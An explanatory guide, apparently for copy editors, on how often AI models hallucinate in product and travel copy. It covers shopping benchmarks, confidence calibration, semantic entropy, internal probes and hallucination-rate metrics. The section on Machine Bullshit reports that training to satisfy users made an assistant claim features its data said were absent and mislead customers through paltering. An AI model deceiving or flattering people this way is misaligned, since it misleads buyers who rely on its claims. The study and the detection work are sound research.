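Product details change often and differ between countries, so a model that can search the web should do better than one that relies on memory. Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this at ByteDance in *ShoppingComp*, using 145 shopping tasks that 35 experts helped to prepare. The tasks concern real products on the open web, and many have long lists of requirements. For one task about a gaming mouse, only three of the 34 candidates the researchers gathered met every requirement. Some requirements are implicit. For example, a rice cooker for three or four people needs a capacity of about three litres.

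The researchers scored the search separately from the reasons a model gave. For the search, they compared the model's recommendations with a list of products that people had verified. Precision is the share of the recommendations that are on the list, recall is the share of the list that the model finds, and F1 combines the two. They also measured how many of the requirements an average recommendation met. For the reasons, an LLM judge took each recommended product and each requirement in turn and decided whether the model's explanation was factually correct and logical:

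rationale validity = (number of sound explanations) / (number of requirements × number of products)

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Requirements met | Sound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.5% | 24.6% | 30.0% | 68.2% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 26.0% | 17.8% | 52.1% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.3% | 16.4% | 15.8% | 57.1% | 88.0% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 17.7% | 30.9% | 22.5% | 59.3% | 83.1% |
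| Gemini Deep Research | 21.2% | 24.4% | 22.7% | 62.4% | 87.7% |

GPT-5.2's F1 score of 17.8% is a poor search result, but it does not mean that 82% of its statements were false. Its recommendations met about half of the requirements on average, so many were probably real products that fell short in some way. Its explanations were sound about as often as the experts'. An explanation can be sound even if the product is unsuitable, for instance if the model describes a vacuum cleaner as heavier than the buyer wanted. The experts' F1 score was only 30%, which suggests the tasks are hard for anyone.

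For someone editing product copy, the explanations matter more than the search. Even if 91.7% of explanations are sound, many products could have an unsound one, because nearly half of the tasks have eight or more requirements. If a product has eight, and each explanation has an independent 8.3% chance of being unsound, about half of such products will have at least one unsound explanation. Small differences between the systems mean little, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google Search, agreed with people on only 94.5% of individual decisions about the reports.

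Without search, the models found only 1 to 3% of the listed products, far fewer than with it. But more searching did not reliably make their explanations sounder. The two Deep Research systems, which read many web pages before writing a report, had the highest F1 scores of any AI system tested. But ChatGPT's version gave sound explanations less often than GPT-5.2, while Google's did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro. Tou and colleagues suggest that combining so much evidence may make a report less faithful to the facts. The comparison can't confirm this, because the Deep Research systems may differ from the other models in more than how much they read.

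The models did worst on safety. In 48 tasks, the experts had hidden a hazard that a good adviser would mention. A typical hazard is putting a metal container in a combination oven in microwave mode. Human experts handled 77.1% of these tasks properly, compared with 35.4% for GPT-5.2 and 28.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. A claim-by-claim check will miss an omitted warning because the model states nothing false, which is also why the omission is not a hallucination. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

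### Gaps in the specification

Product copy often starts from a table of features with some entries missing. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how a model handles these gaps and how training on human feedback changes this. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to the truth.

The researchers set up 1,200 scenarios in a virtual shop. In each one, a customer asks an AI assistant to help choose among three products and wants a particular feature, such as 5G on a phone. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of features. The researchers made three versions of every scenario, in which the table listed the feature as present, absent, or unspecified for the cheapest product. Another model judged whether the assistant claimed that the feature was present.

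The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying users.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant expressed uncertainty about 62.3% of the unspecified features before training and 9.7% afterwards. Some of its claims about these features might be true in a real shop, but the assistant had no basis for them. The claims in the last row, however, are false and contradict information the assistant had been given.

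Liang and colleagues also tried to find out whether training had damaged the model's knowledge of the products. They estimated how likely the model considered each feature to be from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice question, then compared these beliefs with its claims:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after training. The researchers conclude that the model's claims depended less on the truth after training, though the model had not become much more confused about what was true.

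This is stronger evidence than Naboulsi's that post-training can reward fabrication, because the aim of the training was known. But that aim was narrow, Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and commercial developers also train models to be accurate. On a wider set of 2,400 scenarios covering many kinds of assistant, unverified claims rose by about 9%, compared with 56% in the shop.

A prompt can have a similar effect without further training. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both a customer and a company whose interests conflicted, unverified claims increased by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Requests for product copy usually come from the seller, so they may create some of the same pressure.

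True statements can do even more harm when they are chosen to give a false impression, which is called paltering. In one of the wider set of scenarios, for example, an investment fund's past returns are praised without any mention of its high risks. Paltering was the most serious way the trained assistant misled customers in the shop. It reduced the quality of their choices more than unverified claims did, and its effect nearly doubled after training. An editor therefore needs to check what the copy leaves out of the specification.

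### Property listings with complete data

A model given the relevant facts can describe a product more exactly than a professional does. Yang's doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), describes AI Realtor, a system that writes listings for homes in Chicago. Software gives it each home's price, floor area and number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and suggests which attractions to emphasise. Yang compared its listings with those professional estate agents had written for the property site Zillow.

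GPT-4o checked each listing against the data. For details that had to be exact, such as the number of bathrooms, a listing's score was the share of its stated details that were correct. AI Realtor's listings scored higher than the agents', and human checkers confirmed this. For details that only had to be roughly right, such as the address, the human checkers found little difference.

The agents lost points mostly because of loose wording. One listing gave the floor area as "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft", which rounds it up by 9% but also includes the exact figure. Yang accepts that it is debatable whether this is a hallucination. A model fine-tuned on agents' listings had the same weakness, apparently because it no longer routinely copied figures exactly. The check covered only details in the data, so it didn't measure the accuracy of other claims, such as how quiet the street is.

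AI Realtor's one memorable failure with readers was describing a flat as "among the top 2% for amenities in Chicago", which a participant comparing listings called nonsense. The system had ranked the flat against others, so the number may have had some basis, but a buyer could not tell what it measured, whereas it was clear what the Gouda figure was a share of.

These results are compatible with those from the virtual shop, because AI Realtor had exact figures to copy, while the shop assistant often lacked information and had learned to please the customer. A publisher can probably reduce errors by giving the model a full specification. Marking missing details "not stated" may also help, but the trained assistant claimed features even when its table showed that they were absent, so the copy still needs checking against the specification.

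### Summaries of customer reviews

Models also summarise customer reviews, and a summary can mislead shoppers even if every detail is true. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study by Abeer Alessa and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. Seventy people read either original reviews of common products or chatbots' summaries of them. After reading positive summaries, participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews.

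The chatbots changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases. This may be because models give more weight to the beginning of a text. If a review opens by praising a kettle's looks and ends by reporting that the lid broke after a month, the summary may include the praise but omit the broken lid.

The gap of 31 percentage points is weaker evidence about AI than it appears. The study compared AI summaries with full reviews rather than with summaries by people, so brevity alone might explain part of the gap. Participants also reported what they would buy without spending any money. The "alarming 60% hallucination rate" in Live Science's headline seems to come from a separate task, in which models judged whether news stories were true, including stories about events after their training. The article connects this figure with questions about the products, but it should not be used as an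 error rate for product descriptions.

To check a summary of reviews, an editor can read a sample of the originals, including some with low ratings, and see whether the summary keeps the same balance of praise and criticism. The editor can also check how many reviews support each claim, since "Customers love the quiet motor" may rest on only two.

### Checking product copy

Many false product details are true of another version, country or year, so the editor should first establish the exact model, market and date. The full model code is on the packaging or the product's label, and every letter matters, as the Lexus example shows. The Cadillac example shows why the market and year matter. A recommendation also needs a date, because a phone that was a sensible purchase at launch may have since lost software support.

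Once the editor has the model code, the best source for dimensions, functions and the length of the guarantee is the maker's specification sheet or manual for that market. A retailer's page is weaker evidence because it may reproduce the copy under review. Tou and colleagues saw both approaches when they asked AI systems for a gaming monitor. GPT-5 searched for particular models and checked them against makers' specifications and reviews on RTINGS, a testing site. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran one broad search and took most of its evidence from a single Amazon page.

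A maker's own statements are weak evidence of its awards, safety and market share. To check a certification, the editor should search the register of the organisation that grants it and confirm that the entry covers this model, rather than a related model or a single component. Some marks have no such entry. The CE mark on a kettle sold in Europe, for instance, is usually the maker's own declaration. Regulators' recall lists are worth searching even when the copy makes no claim about safety, since they may reveal a hazard.

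To check an endorsement, the editor should find the product on the named reviewer's own page, confirm the model and year, and read the full verdict. A link to a genuine buying guide does not support the endorsement if the guide recommends something else. To check a statistic, the editor needs to know who counted, what they counted, and where and when. If nobody can answer, the number should be removed, as it was from Google's advertisement.

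The following copy and all the evidence in the table are invented. The editor is preparing the text for a British shop.

> This example is invented. "The Tolwick K20 kettle holds 1.7 litres, keeps water hot for an hour and comes with a five-year guarantee. Tolwick makes it in Sheffield, and it carries the Greenhob energy mark. *Kitchen Bench* magazine named it the best kettle of 2026, and one in four British homes has one."

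| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It holds 1.7 litres | The UK specification sheet for the K20 agrees | Supported |
| It keeps water hot for an hour | The sheet marks this function "no" for the K20 and "yes" for the K25 | Contradicted |
| It has a five-year guarantee | Tolwick's UK guarantee page gives two years | Contradicted |
| Tolwick makes it in Sheffield | The label names another country, and only the head office is in Sheffield | Contradicted |
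| It carries the Greenhob mark | The scheme's register lists every certified kettle, and the K20 is not there | Contradicted |
| *Kitchen Bench* named it the best kettle of 2026 | The magazine's own test ranks it third | Contradicted |
| One in four British homes has one | No page names a survey | Not found |

The editor can see from the K25 entry that the hot-water claim probably came from that model, and that the copy may include other K25 features too. If an archived page showed that Tolwick once gave the K20 a five-year guarantee, that error would count as outdated information rather than a hallucination. The editor should cut the claim about British homes unless the shop can produce the survey.

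## Using the model's own behaviour as a warning sign

The editor had to consult five sources to check one paragraph about the Tolwick kettle. Checking would be faster if the model's own behaviour showed which claims were doubtful. Anyone using a chatbot can ask how sure it is, repeat a question or reword it. Only some developer interfaces provide token probabilities, and reading a model's internal activity usually requires a copy of the model. All of these signals measure how settled the model's answer is, but a settled answer can still be false.

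### Stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask for a percentage. To test such figures, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. The researchers scored the results with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

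Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if the stated confidence was 90%, but only about 0.06 if it was 25%. A model that guessed at random and always gave 25% as its confidence would average 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Some questions had answers no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. The best models gave about 25% confidence on these, so they can report that they are guessing when the question makes it obvious, but a question about a small town's river looks much more answerable.

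Stated confidence is less informative in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters claim near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that models hold well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but in a direction of their internal representations almost unrelated to the one that carries stated confidence. The confidence they state may therefore draw on very little of that information.

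Models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with an answer, then asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's turn or in the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. Flattery alone would have made the models more confident in the user's answers instead.

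An editor can check a claim by opening a new chat and pasting it in as part of the question, instead of typing "Are you sure?" under the model's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting answers as the user's instead of the model's own improved calibration but did not eliminate overconfidence. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should total 100%, but it totalled 198 to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135 to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The change also lowered confidence in right answers, so a lower percentage alone does not show that a claim is false.

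### Repeating the question

Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers avoids relying on the model's description of itself. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, does this. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) explains that the method assumes facts recur across samples while inventions vary. SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, so it might flag the Ostlebridge sentence without showing that the river was the problem.

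Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured the variation in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a language model group them, putting two answers together only if each implied the other. "The Carrow" and "Ostlebridge stands on the River Carrow" would count as one answer. In the version that needs only the text, the share of answers in each group serves as its probability, p:

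Semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the groups

Suppose a chatbot answers "Which river does Ostlebridge stand on?" ten times, with these invented results.

| River named | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrow | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Wenn | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Lodd | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same river, and 2.30 if they named ten different ones. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would also score 2.30 even if they all named the Carrow. The result suggests the river needs checking, but it doesn't identify the correct river. The most common answer here is wrong, because the town stands on the Wenn.

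Researchers usually judge such a signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. Grouping answers by meaning can still go wrong, as when a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the software treated these as conflicting answers.

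To apply the method to GPT-4's biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. They then collected three new answers to each question and compared them with the claim. Regenerating the sentence would not have worked as well, because the new version might have covered a different part of the person's life. For the same reason, an editor would do better to ask the model about the river than to request another paragraph about Ostlebridge.

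### Rewording the question

A model may answer a question the same way every time, then give a different answer when the question is reworded. Kim and colleagues use this to sort errors. They re-ask questions the model has answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding information. They call the error a semantic illusion if any response is right, expressed uncertainty if none is right but at least one expresses doubt, and a confabulation if all are wrong and none expresses doubt.

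Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word in the same way as Farquhar and colleagues. A claim that a tool "detects confabulations" is therefore ambiguous without a definition.

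Kim and colleagues tried 30 rewordings of each question and found that about ten were enough for the labels to agree well with those from the full set (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Adding rewordings can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured confabulation rate is an upper limit.

Right answers were often rare even when they appeared. For the median semantic illusion, 17% of rewordings produced the right answer in Gemma 3 12B and 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. If each rewording had an independent 13% chance, ten rewordings would all miss the right answer about a quarter of the time. Taking the majority answer would usually select a wrong one.

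The case for the new labels rests partly on an audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as confident error. Another 40% included any factual error, and the rest used the term for unfaithful or inconsistent text. In 15% of the papers, the authors concluded that the model needed outside knowledge, but most had not tested whether a rewording would fix the error. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

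### The test applied to a guarantee

Suppose a model has written that the Tolwick K20 kettle comes with a five-year guarantee. The test then has five steps.

1. Turn the claim into a question that leaves out the answer, such as "How long is the guarantee on a Tolwick K20 kettle bought in Britain?"
2. Write ten rewordings that add no hints. "For how many years does Tolwick guarantee the K20 in the UK?" is suitable, but "Does the K20 have a five-year guarantee?" is not, because it supplies an answer.
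3. Ask each one in a new chat with search turned off. In some of them, invite the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.
4. Group the answers by meaning, so that "24 months" joins "two years".
5. Find the guarantee on the maker's UK page and label the error.

The next table shows three invented outcomes. In each case the original answer was five years and the real guarantee is two.

| Answers to the ten rewordings | Label |
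|---|---|
| Seven "five years", two "two years", one "I don't know" | Semantic illusion |
| Eight "five years", one "three years", one "I don't know" | Expressed uncertainty |
| Ten "five years" | Confabulation |

The labels depend on the right answer, so the editor can't assign them before the lookup in step 5. After step 4, the editor has only a warning or, in the last case, no warning at all. An evaluator with an answer key can label thousands of errors this way and see which kind a model tends to make.

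A semantic illusion is also weaker evidence here than in a trivia test. Kim and colleagues take a right answer to mean that the model can access the relevant knowledge. But kettle guarantees come in only a few lengths, so a model could easily answer "two years" at some point by guessing. The same result for a 13-digit product code would be much more convincing.

### What detectors flag

Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using short factual questions and the same Gemma and Llama models. The methods received only the original questions. The table covers the seven methods that estimate uncertainty. "Invited" means the labelling included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

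| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, not invited | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Errors missed, not invited | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected, not invited | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Flagged errors corrected, invited | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

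These detectors flag expressed doubt more readily than confident error. A detector can therefore score well overall by catching errors that a reader could have noticed from the wording. However, the results varied widely between methods, and the 50.4% miss rate applies only to the 4% of errors that remained confabulations after the invitation.

The label also applies to the question as a whole, so a question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt under any of the conditions, even if its original answer was confident. Some of the errors in the last column may therefore have looked like plain statements of fact. Where this happened, the detectors picked up doubt that the original answer did not show, which is more useful than the headline finding suggests.

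The invitation is worth using because it takes an editor only one sentence to write and it turned most confabulations into expressions of uncertainty. But that result came from many attempts, across 30 wordings and several sampling settings, so a single invitation may well produce another confident "five years".

Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, and that share was still only about 20%. Among the uncertainty signals, agreement between samples was best for correcting semantic illusions, while internal activity was most useful for confabulations. This gives developers and evaluators a reason to examine a model's internal activity if they can.

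### Token probabilities

When a model gives the Carrow and the Wenn nearly equal probability, the near-tie is visible in its probabilities but not in its sentence. Collecting these probabilities takes almost no extra work because the model computes them anyway. They work best on short answers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, measured how widely Llama 3.1 8B spread its probability over the possible next tokens. This measure had an AUROC of 0.94 for trivia answers but 0.74 for long responses. In a long response, a model can be uncertain about phrasing or which fact to mention next without being uncertain about the fact itself.

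Results also differ between models. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on short factual questions, and token probabilities scored between 0.53 and 0.62, not far above chance. Post-training may be part of the reason. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to answer options with how often those options were right. The average gap was 4 to 10 percentage points in base models and 11 to 42 points in the post-trained versions, which are used as chatbots.

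### Probes that mark false names

Models have internal features that respond to familiar and unfamiliar names, so a program might detect a doubtful name as the model writes it. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to do this. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers at each token:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of internal numbers, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a false entity. Entities include names, dates and citations. To create training examples, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in thousands of responses and labelled it as supported or not.

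On long responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. It caught about 72% of false entities while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. In an article with 200 entities, 20 of them false, a probe this good would flag about 14 false entities and 18 true ones, and miss six false ones. An editor would have about 32 entities to check instead of 200, but more than half of the flags would be false alarms.

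When the researchers planted errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probes also target false entities rather than false relations, so they could miss a false claim about the Carrow if the river is real. They did sometimes flag longer false phrases.

A probe trained on one model worked almost as well on text from another, so a publisher could run finished copy through an open model and read the probe's scores. Performance may drop more when the subject changes. Yao and colleagues found that an existing type of probe scored 0.82 on biomedical questions when trained on such questions, but only 0.55 when trained on general ones. Their own probe, which leaves out the part of the answer's internal representation that points in the same direction as the question's, scored 0.77 after the same general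 training. None of these studies tested product specifications.

Later work has changed both the probes and how they are used. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the single formula with a small neural network and reports better detection. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct itself. One probe located factual claims in the model's writing, and another estimated whether each was false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct any claim the second probe flagged, and further probes rewarded good corrections.

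The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the model making fewer errors on its own, 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting those corrections while the model was still writing, which improved what it wrote next. This fits the evidence that one error leads to another, and it suggests that a warning is more useful before the article is finished.

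High detection scores should be read with some caution. *PARALLAX* (2026) points out that in MedHallu, a set of medical questions, GPT-4 could see the reference answer when it wrote the test responses. At least one detection method then detected similarity to the reference text instead of signs of hallucination. An evaluator should prefer tests in which the model wrote its errors unprompted.

### When every answer agrees

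Comparing samples cannot expose an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that stayed the same across 15 samples and the model's single most probable response. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is about chance or worse. This follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, since identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong.

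Other signals also weakened. Probes trained on the same kind of question scored 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors but only 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated ones, so some trace of the error remained inside the model. Varying errors became rarer in larger models, but repeated errors did not. As models improve, repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, and checks for agreement between answers tend to miss them.

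A second model can help detect errors that the first one repeats. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. Adding a probe that read the answer through a different model raised detection of repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. An editor without access to probes could ask a chatbot from another company the guarantee question. Agreement between the two would still be weak confirmation, because both may have learned the same error, such as the Gouda statistic, from the web.

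Checking an outside source is the only test when the model's answers agree and no internal signal is available. It is also the only test for facts that may have changed. If Tolwick cut the guarantee from five years to two after the training data ended, a model could still answer "five years" however the question was worded, with high token probabilities and no unusual internal activity, because that was what it had learned.

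Editors often don't know which model wrote the copy they receive. If they ask another chatbot the same question ten times, they are testing that chatbot's certainty, not that of the model that wrote the copy. The answers can still help editors decide which claims in a long list to check first, starting with those that produce disagreement or "I don't know". Claims that produce ten matching answers can wait, but editors still need to check them against a source, such as a map for a river or the maker's page for a guarantee.

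## Measuring how often a model hallucinates

Someone choosing a model to write travel or catalogue copy needs to know its hallucination rate, which depends heavily on what the test counts. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 67.2% of the questions in one test correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The model gave wrong answers to about 24% of all the questions.

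### Two models and five measures

Suppose an evaluator asks two models the same 1,000 factual questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 550 right and 450 wrong. Model B gets 500 right and 100 wrong, and abstains on the other 400.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all questions | 55% | 50% |
| Errors per question | wrong / all questions | 45% | 10% |
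| Errors per attempted answer | wrong / (right + wrong) | 45% | 16.7% |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 100% | 20% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions | +10 | +40 |

Model A scores better on accuracy, but Model B scores better on the other four measures. A developer who looks only at accuracy would pick Model A, which makes four and a half times as many errors. This is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

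Errors per attempted answer is usually the most relevant measure for an editor, who wants to know how likely a given statement is to be false and rarely sees abstentions in finished copy. Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly shows how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the answer, but not how often it lacks one. A model with 950 right answers, 50 wrong ones and no abstentions would score 100% on this second measure, the same as Model A, although it is wrong only 5% of the time.

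A model can also keep its error rates low by answering almost nothing, so an error rate should be reported alongside accuracy. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones combines the two, but it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If a false ferry time does three times as much harm as a true one does good, Model A's score drops to −80 and Model B's to +20.

The evaluator should also report how far each rate could be off because of which questions happened to be in the sample. For a rate p from n questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

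p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Model B's errors per question therefore lie between 8.1% and 11.9%, and Model A's between 41.9% and 48.1%. Model A's lead in accuracy is much less certain. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the interval for the five-point lead runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points. These intervals allow only for chance in drawing the questions, not for questions that are unlike the model's real work or for mistakes in grading.

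### How the choice of questions changes the rate

Many tests use short questions with a single answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, explains that this format makes factuality much easier to measure, because a long response can contain dozens of claims. The paper leaves open whether a model that becomes more factual in short answers also becomes more factual in long text.

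Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that the original set was a poor sample even of short questions. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and nearly a third of all its questions asked for a date. Haas and colleagues cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and tracked the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at each step. The score is an F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are correct. (Model A would score 55 and Model B 62.5.)

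| After this step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Removing shared sources and near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Removing sources whose publishers restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balancing topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Removing or correcting questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accepting a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
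| Removing questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Accepting a range of answers raised the score by 1.9 points without removing any questions. The longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, can now be anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Some of the model's earlier "errors" were therefore faults in the answer key. The last step removed easy questions, which lowered the score again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.6 was the best result when Haas and colleagues published the test in September 2025, but the questions are deliberately difficult, and the model would probably score higher on everyday ones.

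Alansari and Luqman (2026) went further in selecting for difficulty in *HalluScore*. They collected 1,500 question-and-answer pairs in Arabic, removed unclear ones, and kept those most likely to make several models hallucinate. They later added questions they had not tried on any model, bringing the final set to 827. A set like this is good for finding weaknesses, but its error rate would greatly overstate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

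Their human graders also looked for partial hallucinations, in which a model answers the main question correctly and then adds an invented fact. A model might give the right opening year for Ostlebridge's covered market and then name the wrong architect. A grader who checks only the year would mark the answer correct, so a short-answer test can miss the kind of error that matters most in prose.

An evaluator may also want to separate facts that a model fails to recall from facts that were never in its training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test, meaning one without search, in which Wikipedia supports every answer. These facts were probably in the training data, so a wrong answer suggests a failure of recall. The questions reflect what many users ask about, and the answers either never change or are tied to a date. Bang and colleagues take a similar approach in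 PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer part of HalluLens. A hallucination rate based on Wikipedia is likely to be too low for a publisher that writes about small towns and obscure products.

### AA-Omniscience and the scores of late 2026

Claude Fable 5.1's two figures come from a test called AA-Omniscience. Its first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, it dropped a question about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a given price because it had no single clear answer.

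The models answer without search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. An LLM judge then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. With c, p, i and a for the numbers in the four categories,

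Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

A model that abstained on every question would score zero on the index, and in November 2025 only three of 36 models did better. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, so GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all the questions and Grok 4 on about 39%.

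Scores rose sharply over the following year. Claude Fable 5.1's figures imply an index of about 43, the same as its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, because the newer model was right on 1.8% more of the questions and wrong on 1.8% more. Its hallucination rate still rose by nine points, from 63.6% to 72.6%, partly because the denominator contained fewer questions. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by four points. Its errors per question therefore fell by at least 44%.

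In October 2026 a harder version, v1.1, replaced the original. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had published. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The next table gives figures from the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, where the index is now called the net score. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published, rounded ones.

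| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 59% | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Errors per question | about 5% | about 22% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon differ in the same way as the invented pair. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score because it makes far fewer errors. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score is no higher than 46, so it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

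Treating the 3,000 questions as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about ±2 points for Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and ±3 points for Claude Fable 5.1's. Claude Opus 5.5, which came second with 48, may therefore be no better than Claude Fable 5.1. Jackson and colleagues found that repeated runs of the first version gave almost the same index, so the scores are stable on those questions, but a different set of questions could change the ranking.

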